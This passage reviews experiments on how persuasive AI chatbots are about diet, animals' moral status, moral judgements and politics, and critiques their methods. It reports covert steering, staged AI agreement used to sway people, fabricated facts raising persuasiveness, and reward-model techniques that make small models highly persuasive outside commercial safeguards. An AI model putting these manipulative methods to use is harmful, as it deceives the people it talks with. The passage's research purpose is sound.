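The human persuaders were better at finding out about the characters they were talking to. They asked 1.7 questions per conversation that could reveal details about the character, such as whether it had a nut allergy, while GPT-4 asked 0.8. To see what the players had revealed, the researchers gave GPT-4 only the players' side of each conversation and asked it to reconstruct the character. For the vegan dilemma, the reconstructions scored 80.2 for similarity to the original after a conversation with a person and 77.6 after one with GPT-4. The humans were also more willing to admit not knowing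 something. GPT-4 readily gave specific advice, and the researchers warn that some of it could be outdated or invented.

Across the 42 conversations, those with a larger share of questions meant to find out more tended to have smaller changes in ratings (a correlation of −0.46). Conversations with more practical help, such as recommending a plant-based protein or a way to make cooking fun, tended to have larger changes (0.45). GPT-4 gave 6.6 sentences of practical help per conversation, and the humans gave 1.5. The humans usually typed only one or two sentences at a time, so a question tended to replace advice.

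This doesn't show that practical help persuaded the players. Those who were warming to the idea may have asked for more tips. GPT-4 also gave more help than the human persuaders and had better results, which would produce a correlation even if the help made no difference. Within each type of persuader, the correlation was only 0.30 for humans and 0.40 for GPT-4, and with 21 conversations it has to reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant. Practical tips backfired in the experiment by Graça and colleagues, though they may work better on people who have already asked for advice.

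The researchers also advised the human persuaders, but not GPT-4, to be concise and focus on one or two arguments. This may partly explain why GPT-4 wrote 8.1 sentences of argument per conversation and the humans wrote 2.0.

### Selling a diet to a fictional person

The vegan conversations had little to do with morality. Chockkalingam and colleagues sorted the arguments into health, money, the environment, convenience and taste, with no category for animals, although the human persuaders' briefing listed animal welfare as a possible argument. GPT-4 talked mostly about taste and health. Of the seven characters, only Lucas, a recent graduate working in marketing, had an explicitly ethical reason for considering veganism. The experiment therefore provides evidence about recommending a vegan diet, but hardly any evidence about changing people's minds on the treatment of animals.

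Role-play is a further difficulty, because the players' ratings are guesses about what a fictional person would do. A devoted meat-eater can decide that Theo is convinced without changing their own opinion, and a player who found the arguments compelling might still decide that the nuts would hold Theo back. All seven characters were already thinking about going vegan, unlike most people who eat meat. Chockkalingam and colleagues acknowledge that someone actually in these circumstances might have reacted differently, and that they did not test whether the effect lasted.

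### Asking for everything or asking for less

Animal campaigners disagree about how much to ask for. Abolitionists demand an immediate end to all use of animals, while "new welfarists" accept gradual steps towards it. Antonia Gefahrt compared the two strategies in a psychology master's thesis at the University of Salzburg, using a chatbot as the campaigner. A forum post by emre kaplan (2025), *Experiment testing communication styles of Melanie Joy vs. Gary Francione*, shared the findings. Joy is the psychologist who proposed the first three of the 4Ns, and Francione is a legal scholar and prominent abolitionist.

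Gefahrt randomly assigned 216 people to one of the strategies. Participants watched a video message, had a chat, and answered questions before and after. The abolitionist version produced more negative feelings towards vegans and more rejection of vegan products. The gradual version showed a "trend" towards stronger intentions to eat fewer animal products. Researchers generally use that word for a difference that isn't statistically significant, so the evidence that the abolitionist version causes negative reactions is stronger than the evidence that the gradual version changes intentions.

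Gefahrt presented the work to activists at an animal rights conference. AR Conference's summary, *Abolitionism vs. new welfarism* (2025), adds that the gradual approach isn't always better. Its advantage was in reducing consumption, and other psychological factors influenced whether people were willing to give up animal products entirely. A campaigner who wants a few committed vegans might therefore choose a different approach from one who wants many people to eat a little less meat.

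Participants' sense that the message threatened their rights statistically accounted for the differences between the strategies. This resembles reactance, but Gefahrt randomised the strategy, not the feeling, so a sense of threat may accompany rejection without causing it. Faunalytics' *Moderate Vs. Radical Messaging In NGOs* describes a similar pattern in a study of human-written messages, which estimated a net effect on pro-animal actions of +0.4% for a welfarist message and −6.4% for an abolitionist one.

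The thesis compares ways of campaigning and does not measure how persuasive AI is. Every participant received one of the two messages, so even the gentler one may have worked no better than sending no message. Participants also received the video and the chat together, so the thesis cannot isolate the chatbot's effect. Gefahrt is a vegan advocate, according to AR Conference's *Antonia Gefahrt*, but that commitment does not obviously favour either strategy. Kaplan admits that the results fit their existing beliefs.

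### A second AI that appears to be persuaded

A campaigner can also influence people by showing them how others react. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested whether people would change their minds when an AI companion appeared to change its own. The topic was eating regular or nutritionally balanced meals, not eating meat. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and used GPT-4.1 to write the messages of both a persuader and the companion, Yuu, which they presented as a "dialogue agent".

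In one group, the participant talked with the persuader alone for five turns. In the others, Yuu joined as someone else to be persuaded and raised doubts at first. At the third turn, Yuu either agreed with the persuader or kept doubting. Some participants first had five turns of small talk with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

Sasaki and Inaba measured the change in attitude on a five-point scale. Subtracting the differences they report gives each group's result compared with the persuader alone:

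| Yuu's behaviour | Small talk first? | Difference from persuader alone (steps) | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes round | Yes | +0.27 | No |
| Comes round | No | −0.16 | No |
| Keeps doubting | Yes | −0.36 | Yes |

After small talk, a companion that came to agree was much more persuasive than one that kept doubting, with a difference of 0.63. The claim that humans follow the companion is based on this result. But a companion that came to agree was not clearly more persuasive than having no companion, so the best-supported conclusion is that a sceptical companion makes persuasion harder.

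Participants' acceptance jumped at the third turn, just when Yuu agreed. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, while rereading the conversation. They had also practised on ten examples of judging whether an AI had accepted persuasion, which probably drew their attention to the moment when Yuu gave in. For the attitude questions, participants reported how they usually ate before the study's conversation took place, but afterwards they reported how they would like to eat. Many people would like to eat better than they do, so a rise within a group does not show persuasion, and only the comparisons between groups are informative.

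At the third turn, the software replaced Yuu's instructions with new ones telling it to agree, regardless of what the persuader had written. A participant who took Yuu's agreement as a sign that the advice was sound was relying on a staged event, so the technique is closer to manipulation than to giving reasons. The technique might in principle affect the belief that eating meat is normal, which did not measurably weaken in Karakaş and Jaeger's study, but Sasaki and Inaba did not test this.

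### Simulated meat-eaters

Some researchers have also replaced the human participant with a language model. In Ahnert, Wurth and colleagues' *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025), one copy of Meta's Llama 3 tried to persuade another to eat less meat. The second copy played either an open-minded young woman in a city or a conservative older man in the countryside. In 400 five-round conversations, it repeatedly filled in a questionnaire about its intention to eat less meat. The simulated man's intention fell at first and later recovered, much like the backlash that some studies of people have found.

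These results are not evidence about people. The researchers designed one character to be easy to persuade and the other to be hard, so the difference between them was built in. The simulated answers were also too consistent, as attitudes and intentions correlated at 0.96. Ahnert and colleagues expect persuasion to work less well on humans, because developers build conversational models to be agreeable. They propose using simulations to find messages worth testing on real participants.

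Which model ranks as the most persuasive depends on the simulation. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted the meat dialogues and eight other automated tests, and ran all nine on the same 15 models. The average correlation between the rankings from the eight reliable tests was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Part of the disagreement arose because some models refused certain tasks, and refusals were scored as zero.

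### Closer to the plate and the shopping basket

*Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot for people with mixed feelings about improving their diet. The chatbot was modelled on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for change. After the conversation, participants had stronger intentions to change their diet right away, but their knowledge and perceptions did not change. The chatbot may have helped people act on what they already believed. However, the documentary tested by Mathur and colleagues also raised intentions, and it had no detectable effect on what people ate.

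Food diaries are a better measure, though they still depend on honest and complete reporting. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week randomised trial in which 81 people logged their meals in the app MyFitnessPal and used a chatbot. The chatbot sent 26 people feedback from fixed templates. For another 27, a language model reworded the messages, and the remaining 28 could also get nutritional counselling from a language model. Comparing the groups shows what the model adds to an ordinary chatbot.

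The trial shows how hard this kind of research is. The chatbot temporarily lost access to the diaries, and the researchers had to retrain the counselling model. With about 27 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was around d = 0.76 or larger, which is more than ten times the pooled effect of human campaigns on consumption of meat and animal products. The trial therefore can't rule out modest benefits, despite its discouraging title, which refers to nutrition in general rather than to meat.

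A language model can also change which dishes are offered instead of trying to persuade people in conversation. *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025) tested menus revised by AI, including some by OpenAI's o1-preview, on 514 people who were neither vegetarian nor vegan. The researchers recorded the animal products in the dishes people chose and how satisfied people were. In one version, they replaced o1-preview's descriptions with plain lists of ingredients to separate the effect of the wording from that of the dishes. The restaurant was hypothetical, so participants did not pay for or eat what they chose.

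The form of the conversation may matter as much as the arguments. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, studied product packaging rather than diet. They assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, one of four talking avatars (a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman), or no conversation. Participants then chose between more and less sustainable products on a screen.

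All four avatars led people to make more sustainable choices than no conversation did, with estimated effects from 0.401 to 0.609. The effects were almost the same when compared with the text chatbot (0.398 to 0.604), so typing with the chatbot for at least five minutes changed people's choices hardly more than having no conversation. Only the whale avatar, which described the damage to its own home, also improved environmental attitudes compared with no conversation.

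About two months later, 287 of the participants returned. Those who had talked to the whale still made more sustainable choices than those who had talked to nobody, but not clearly more than those who had talked to the human avatars. The researchers had scheduled another session in between, so the result does not show that the effect of a single conversation lasts two months. The shop existed only on a screen, so choosing the greener product cost the participants nothing.

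## Chatbots that argue about who counts morally and what is wrong

In the role-play about going vegan, GPT-4's advice was mostly about taste and health. A person can accept all of it and still think that an animal's suffering hardly matters. Several experiments have tested whether language models can change people's moral judgements, but only one concerned animals, specifically chimpanzees. The others dealt with everyday wrongdoing, the sale of kidneys and transgender rights, so they are at best indirect evidence about farm animals.

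### Chimpanzees and digital humans

The most direct test of views on moral status is a preregistered study that Carter Allen posted in July 2024 and that appears on moral psychologist Lucius Caviola's forum page. The researchers asked 400 Americans, who resembled the population in age, gender and politics, about chimpanzees and "digital humans", hypothetical future people whose bodies and brains a computer simulates in full. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how intelligent each being is, how much it can suffer, and how bad it would be to harm one. On the last slider, 100 meant as bad as harming a typical human.

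The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to discuss either a chimpanzee or a digital human with GPT-4o. Over four rounds of messages, the model tried to persuade the participant that harming that being is as bad as harming an ordinary human. Afterwards, participants saw their earlier ratings and could change them.

| Being discussed | Rating | Before | After | Reported d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
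| Chimpanzee | Badness of harm | 83.9 | 87.6 | 0.36 |
| Chimpanzee | Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 0.21 |
| Chimpanzee | Intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 0.37 |
| Digital human | Badness of harm | 44.4 | 56.9 | 0.59 |
| Digital human | Capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 | 0.48 |
| Digital human | Intelligence | 76.6 | 80.3 | 0.30 |

Everyone in the study had a persuasive conversation, so each group served as the other's control. People who had discussed chimpanzees also rated digital humans a second time, although GPT-4o had not argued about digital humans with them. The persuasive effect for digital humans is the 12.5-point rise minus the change among people who had discussed chimpanzees. The standardised effects in the table come from this comparison, but the averages before and after do not. The method may also underestimate the effect, because someone who comes to think that a chimpanzee's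 suffering matters as much as a human's may become more generous towards digital humans too.

The standardised effects look larger than those in many other studies partly because of how the researchers calculated them. Dividing the 12.5-point rise by the initial spread of the answers, 36.1, gives only 0.35. The researchers compared changes in ratings and probably divided by the spread of those changes, which is usually narrower.

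### Beliefs about suffering

The researchers had told participants that digital humans would have the same capacity to suffer as biological humans. Participants still rated that capacity at only 53.7 on average, so many evidently did not accept the premise. Those who rated it lower also tended to show less moral concern. Each extra point for the capacity to suffer predicted a rating 0.65 points higher for the badness of harm, compared with only 0.12 for each extra point for intelligence.

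The researchers also estimated how much of GPT-4o's effect on moral concern came from changing people's beliefs about suffering. They report 5.92 points for chimpanzees and 0.60 for digital humans. The two figures are probably swapped, since 5.92 is more than the total 3.7-point rise for chimpanzees. If so, beliefs about suffering could account for nearly half of the rise for digital humans.

The direction of influence is less certain than this calculation suggests. Participants changed both ratings at the same time, so some may have first decided that digital humans deserve more concern and then raised the suffering rating to match. Meat-eaters seem to make a similar adjustment in the other direction, crediting edible animals with fewer mental abilities.

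### The ceiling and the demand effect

The larger rise for digital humans could be mostly a ceiling effect, so it does not show that people are more open-minded about computers than about animals. Participants already rated harm to chimpanzees at 83.9 out of 100, which left room for a rise of only 16.1 points, compared with 55.6 points for digital humans. As a rough comparison of averages, the rises of 3.7 and 12.5 points used up 23% and 22% of the available room. People have also thought less about digital humans, and the subject had not yet become a political dispute.

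The last step of the study encouraged a demand effect. After four rounds with a chatbot arguing for a higher rating, participants saw their old rating beside an instruction to change it if their view had changed. Using the other group as a control removes a general tendency to raise every rating, but not the pressure to change the rating that the conversation was about. The researchers expect that demand effects explain some or much of the result, and they planned to ask the same people again after about a month. Showing the old ratings did reduce random movement, because people who had not changed their minds could leave the sliders alone.

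Chimpanzees are also unusually easy animals to advocate for. Few Americans eat them, so participants could agree with GPT-4o without having to reconsider what they eat. If the same argument were about pigs, people would raise the usual defences of eating meat, and the study provides no evidence of how persuasive GPT-4o would be against those defences.

### Hidden pushes towards leniency or strictness

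People can agree on who counts morally and still disagree about how wrong an act is. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can change people's judgements of how wrong an act is without announcing that it is trying to. The 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, considered eight moderately immoral acts, none involving animals. Examples included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

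Participants rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), spoke with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and followed a hidden rule:

- If the first rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, for instance by mentioning pressure on the wrongdoer.
- If the first rating was below 5, it argued for strictness, for instance by mentioning foreseeable harm.
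- If the first rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random.

In the other four rounds, which were the control, a second chatbot talked with participants about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Both chatbots ran on Doubao, a language model from the Chinese company ByteDance. After 14 to 16 days, 47 participants rated all the acts again.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 at the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though this result comes from only 26 people. Control ratings began at 5.6 and ended at 5.4, a change small enough to be due to chance.

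Participants also rated how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved, and those ratings changed less. Arguments for leniency had no clear effect, and arguments for strictness had one only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned immorality but not punishment. Still, the result suggests that people can come to see an act as less wrong without wanting it punished less.

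Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is indirect evidence, because someone can notice that a chatbot is steering the conversation and still enjoy it. Hiding the attempt raises ethical problems whether or not participants noticed.

### Regression to the mean

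The hidden rule pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme answers also tend to move in those directions by chance. Someone who usually rates an act a 6 might answer 5 one day and 7 another. If a researcher selects the high answers, many will be higher than those people's usual ratings, and the same people will tend to answer lower next time. Unusually low answers will likewise tend to rise. This effect, called regression to the mean, can occur without any persuasion.

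If ratings have the same average and spread on both occasions, the expected second rating is

second = average + r × (first − average),

where r is the correlation between the two ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's ratings keep exactly the same relative positions, and chance would then move nothing. Suppose instead that r is 0.7 and the average is 6, which is close to the participants' actual starting average. A first rating of 7.5 would then fall to about 7.05, and a first rating of 3.2 would rise to about 4.04. Ordinary inconsistency of this size could account for nearly all of the immediate fall in the Hong Kong study and about two thirds of the rise.

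The steady average in the control rounds cannot rule this out, because high ratings could fall while low ones rise, leaving the average unchanged. The overall persuasion score has a similar weakness. In the persuasion rounds, Teng and colleagues counted any move in the chatbot's direction as positive, whether up or down. In the control rounds, they counted only upward moves as positive, so opposite movements cancelled out.

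Teng and colleagues reply to this objection in their supplement. They split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those below 5, and compared each set with the persuasion rounds that began on the same side. Immediately after the conversation, only the ratings in the persuasion rounds had moved. The difference was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) but barely significant at the usual 0.05 level for leniency (p = 0.045). Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to explain the immediate shift. Many people probably still remember a rating they gave five minutes earlier.

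The reply is weaker for the follow-up. By then, high ratings of the control acts, which no chatbot had argued about, had also fallen, and Teng and colleagues accept that this was regression to the mean. Ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, which the team interprets as lasting persuasion. But if the control ratings fell while the others held steady, the gap between them shrank. A test of lasting persuasion would compare the total change from the first rating to the follow-up in both sets, but the reply covers only the change after the conversation. The paper also describes the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the immediate and later ratings could easily be due to chance.

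Even the immediate shift might have come from thinking about the act for five minutes, which people were made to do only in the persuasion rounds. Thinking about any act for that long might make judgements less extreme, whichever side the chatbot takes, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, except when someone had answered exactly 5. Choosing the direction at random for every participant would have tested this, because the chatbot would then sometimes have argued for an even harsher judgement with people who already judged the act harshly.

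### Following advice without following its reasons

If a model changes someone's moral judgement, it matters how. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes being convinced by reasons from deferring, which means accepting a conclusion because of who or what recommends it. It is sensible to defer to a physicist about the states of matter, but many philosophers think morality is different. Landes and colleagues give the example that it seems odd to believe eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, priest or ethics professor says so.

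Philosophers who favour artificial moral advisers often argue that if the adviser judges better than the user, the user will act better by following it. Critics answer that someone who merely follows advice does not learn why an act is wrong, and so does not become better at judging for themselves. The two sides disagree about whether moral advice should mainly produce right answers or also moral understanding.

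In three experiments with British participants, Landes and colleagues tested which process occurs. The dilemmas were everyday conflicts between self-interest and other people's interests. In one, a person agrees to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then learns that someone online would pay $300. Participants answered on a 100-point slider between the selfish and the altruistic option.

The first experiment, with 189 people, used advice that GPT-4o had written for either option. Some participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the supposed source made no detectable difference to their answers.

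In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with problems of their choice. It gave half of them useful answers and the other half absurd ones. For example, it told one person whose teammates were not doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. AdviceAI then appeared to give advice on a dilemma that participants had already answered. Both groups moved towards that advice by similar amounts, even though those who had received absurd answers trusted the chatbot much less.

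These results could mean that people ignored the source and weighed the reasons. The third experiment tested this on 663 people, who all received selfish advice. One group read the original arguments. Another read a recommendation without arguments, plus a neutral summary of the dilemma to make the text equally long. The last group read absurd arguments, including a claim that laptops become sentient and feel unappreciated when they sell for too little.

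The bare recommendation moved answers 6.9 points towards selfishness. The reported averages imply that adding good reasons produced a shift of about 10 points, but the difference from the bare recommendation could be chance. Absurd reasons moved answers 6.9 points the other way, towards altruism. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough and reject it when something is obviously wrong with it. Participants who had read the good reasons were more likely to report that the reasons made them rethink, so people may not know what persuaded them.

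The experiment leaves open whether reasons help to persuade people. Landes and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations in the final answers, which is almost 9 points on this slider. Comparing how much each person's answer changed is more sensitive, but it could still have missed an advantage of 3 points. The summary of the dilemma also repeated that the online buyer would pay $100 more, which is the main selfish reason for selling to that buyer. Participants may have supplied the rest of the argument themselves.

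Landes and colleagues cite a separate 2026 study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, which also found no detectable increase in persuasion when ChatGPT justified its advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Both results concern brief advice about a particular choice. Factual claims appear to matter more when models argue about politics, and reasons might also matter more in a longer conversation about animals.

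### How long the effects last

Few of these experiments measured judgements again after the day of the conversation. Two projects on other moral and political subjects did, with much larger samples than the Hong Kong study. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, tested whether GPT-3.5 could make 632 Americans more favourable to a legal market in kidneys. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 2,877 American adults to a conversation with GPT-4o in favour of transgender rights or to no conversation.

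The table compares the control group with people who talked to a model. For transgender rights, it uses estimates that Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for earlier answers and for people who dropped out. "Spread" means standard deviation, as in Cohen's d.

| Subject and measure | Right after | Later | Later effect clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney market, GPT-3.5 (d) | 0.42 | 0.26 after 1 week | Yes |
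| | | 0.14 after 7 weeks | No |
| | | 0.13 after 18 weeks | No |
| Kidney market or free trade, GPT-4o (d) | 0.36 | 0.13 after 1 week | No |
| Warmth towards transgender people (points out of 100) | 3.9 | 1.7 after 1 week | No |
| Support for transgender rights (spread) | 0.09 | 0.09 after 1 week | No |
| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition (spread) | 0.23 | 0.04 after 1 week | No |

Sheen interprets the kidney results more optimistically. After 18 weeks, people who had talked with the chatbot still rated the market higher than they had at the start (4.27 versus 3.95 on a nine-point scale). The control group, who had written a paragraph explaining their own views, had hardly changed. But the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and only 350 people remained, too few to rule out either a small lasting effect or none.

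The chatbot in Sheen's first study used one of four kinds of argument, appealing to the total benefit to society, people's right to decide about their own bodies, emotion, or a story. All four persuaded people immediately, and none was clearly better than the others. After seven weeks, only the people who had heard stories had clearly moved from their starting point. This is weak evidence that the effect of stories lasts longer, because the differences between the groups could easily have been due to chance. Animal ethics has a similar divide between arguments from suffering and arguments from rights, but the study was about kidney sales, which are too different a subject to show which would persuade more people about animals.

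Sheen's second study used GPT-4o and added free trade as a subject. People who remembered the conversation more vividly had changed their views slightly more after a week (a correlation of 0.12), but those who remembered its arguments more accurately had not changed more than others. This is compatible with people keeping a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it, though changing their views might also have made their memories more vivid.

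In the transgender rights study, the estimated effects on warmth and willingness to act fell by more than half within a week. The estimate for support for rights stayed at 0.09, but only 1,155 people answered again, and the smaller sample made that estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Crabtree and colleagues cite earlier research in which door-to-door conversations with human canvassers reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

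Uneven dropout may have inflated even the immediate effects. About 12% of the people assigned to the chatbot left during the first session, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If those who disliked the message were more likely to leave, the remaining participants would look more persuaded than the whole group was. The usual statistical corrections hardly changed the results, but under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, only the effect on willingness to act remained above zero. The control group had no conversation, so chatbot participants could also have raised every measure by giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

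Crabtree and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to fit its arguments to each person's moral values, as reported in a questionnaire. But it emphasised fairness most in about nine out of ten conversations, even when people cared more about loyalty, authority or purity. Warmth rose 4.8 points more in conversations that stressed both of a person's two main values than in those that stressed neither. The researchers did not randomise how well the arguments fitted, so the personalisation may not have caused this difference. After a week, a better fit no longer predicted greater warmth.

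## How persuasiveness changes with model size, training and instructions

Most of the experiments on diet and moral status tested one model with one set of instructions, so they cannot show whether a larger model, different training or better instructions would have changed more minds. Several larger experiments can show the effects of these changes, but nearly all their topics are political, and none reports a separate result for meat or farm animals.

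### Early comparisons of models

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024) compared five versions of Claude from three generations. Each model wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims, mostly on subjects where few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and then rated their support again. Carrasco-Farré later analysed the vocabulary of some of these arguments.

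Anthropic divided the models into small, fast ones and large, capable ones. Within each class, every new generation changed readers' views more than the one before. Claude 3 Opus was the most persuasive and roughly matched human writers. Prompts that allowed models to invent facts worked best, and prompts that asked for logical reasoning worked better than those that asked for rhetorical and emotional language.

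The control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their ratings, so people evidently don't accept just any argument. But ratings of a contested claim may drift more than ratings of a known fact, and readers may feel freer to please the researchers when there is no right answer. The generations of Claude also differed in size, data and training, so it is unclear from the comparison which of these made the newer models more persuasive.

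A broader study of single political messages, led by Kobi Hackenburg, compared 24 models, of which the most advanced were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but the gains shrank as the models grew. A logarithmic relation has this shape:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here C is the size of the model or the computing power used to train it, and b is the slope, the number of points gained each time C grows tenfold. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 units of computing power adds as many points as going from 1 to 10, but takes 90,000 more units rather than 9.

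### Separating four influences

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), moved from single messages to conversations. They ran three preregistered experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 models and 707 political statements. They recruited 42,357 British adults online, some of whom took part in more than one experiment, which brings the total across experiments to 76,977 participants.

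Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, explained their view, talked with a model and rated the statement again. They could stop after two turns and had to stop after ten. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The control group had a conversation that was not meant to persuade them.

The team varied four things separately:

- Size: they gave open models, which anyone can download and modify, the same generic training in conversation. The models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).
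- Post-training: they trained some models specifically to persuade and compared them with unmodified versions.
- Prompting: they randomly gave the model one of eight instructions on how to persuade.
- Personalisation: they randomly decided whether the model would receive information about the participant.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, all models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
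| Ten times the computing power, identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Ten times the computing power, developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, open models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
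| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Prompt to use information instead of a plain prompt | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

Participants' desire to please the researchers (a demand effect) could inflate the difference between any of these conversations and the control group. It should largely cancel out in comparisons between two persuasive conversations, because participants in both had the same reason to please. These comparisons are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons with the control group.

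### What the slope means

The researchers measured size by the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training. For the open models, their figures equal six operations for every parameter and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. With C in units of 10²¹ operations, the line they fitted to all the models gives this result for the first experiment:

effect = 1.39 + 1.59 × log₁₀(C)

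The formula predicts that doubling the computing power used to train a model adds about half a point to its persuasive effect. Training the August 2024 version of GPT-4o took an estimated 38,100 units of computing power. Its predicted effect was 8.7 points, and its measured effect was 8.4. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, took 7.2 units. Its predicted effect was 2.8 points, but its measured effect was only 1.2, which could be due to chance.

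Among the commercial models, size was a poor guide to persuasiveness. xAI's Grok 3 took an estimated 12 times as much computing power as GPT-4o, but it moved people by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The comparison relies on outside estimates because the companies do not publish these sizes. They also train their models in different, undisclosed ways, which could hide an effect of size.

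### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods of making models more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

Reward modelling worked better. The team trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, the second model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. For Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, this raised the persuasive effect from 5.9 to 9.0 points. This 51% increase is the largest gain from post-training that the paper highlights, but it amounts to about 3 points on the scale.

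Commercial models gained much less. Their drafts may have resembled one another more closely, leaving the second model less to choose from.

With its replies selected in this way, the small Llama model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. However, the model that scored the drafts was a version of GPT-4o, and a small model without a larger one to select its replies might be less persuasive.

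### A hundredfold increase in computing power

Persuasiveness rises by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in model size, so the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase is about 3.2 points. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, although they were probably the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that post-training can matter more than making today's largest models a hundred times bigger.

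The 3.5-point difference overstates the advantage over a hundredfold increase, because it includes conversations in which the second model selected the replies. The difference between the unmodified versions was 3.15 points, almost exactly the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase. The best result from reward modelling alone was slightly smaller, at about 3 points. If the slope for models with identical post-training (1.83) is right, a hundredfold increase would add 3.7 points, more than any of these.

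Gaining 3.5 points through size alone would take 3.5/1.59 = 2.2 tenfold increases, or about 160 times as much computing power. Given the uncertainty in the slope, the range is roughly 44 to 1,900 times. This estimate holds only if the trend continues beyond the largest models tested. A cautious reading is that the best post-training raised persuasiveness about as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power would, presumably at a small fraction of the cost.

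### Facts beat stories and moral appeals

The plain prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, while the others described a strategy in detail. The table gives each strategy's advantage over the plain prompt across all the experiments. The last column counts the claims that could be fact-checked in the first experiment's conversations with GPT-4o on the wider set of issues.

| Strategy | Difference from plain prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
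|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8.0 |
| Mix any of the strategies | +1.37 | 3.4 |
| Argue like a professional debater | +1.26 | 3.9 |
| Describe what other people think | +0.04 | 3.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 2.2 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 1.0 |
| Listen first, then persuade | −1.53 | 0.9 |
| Plain prompt | 0 | 1.6 |

The information prompt raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, a relative increase of 27%. Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation across strategies was 0.77, though the interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99). Across all combinations of model, training and prompt, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and among commercial models 75%.

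This result bears on an old dispute in political psychology. One view is that people defend their side's beliefs against unwelcome facts, so a persuader should appeal to their identity or values. The other is that most people move a little towards whatever new information suggests, whichever side they are on. The experiments favour the second view, at least when the persuader is an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may find a story or a sympathetic question less convincing from an AI than from a person.

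The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims. The information prompt also told models to explain complex points simply, look for facts the person was unlikely to know and cite studies, any of which might have made them more persuasive. On the first ten issues, the debating prompt was slightly more persuasive than the information prompt with fewer claims (5.7 versus 8.9), though the difference could be due to chance. Listening first also uses up turns in a conversation limited to ten, leaving fewer for argument.

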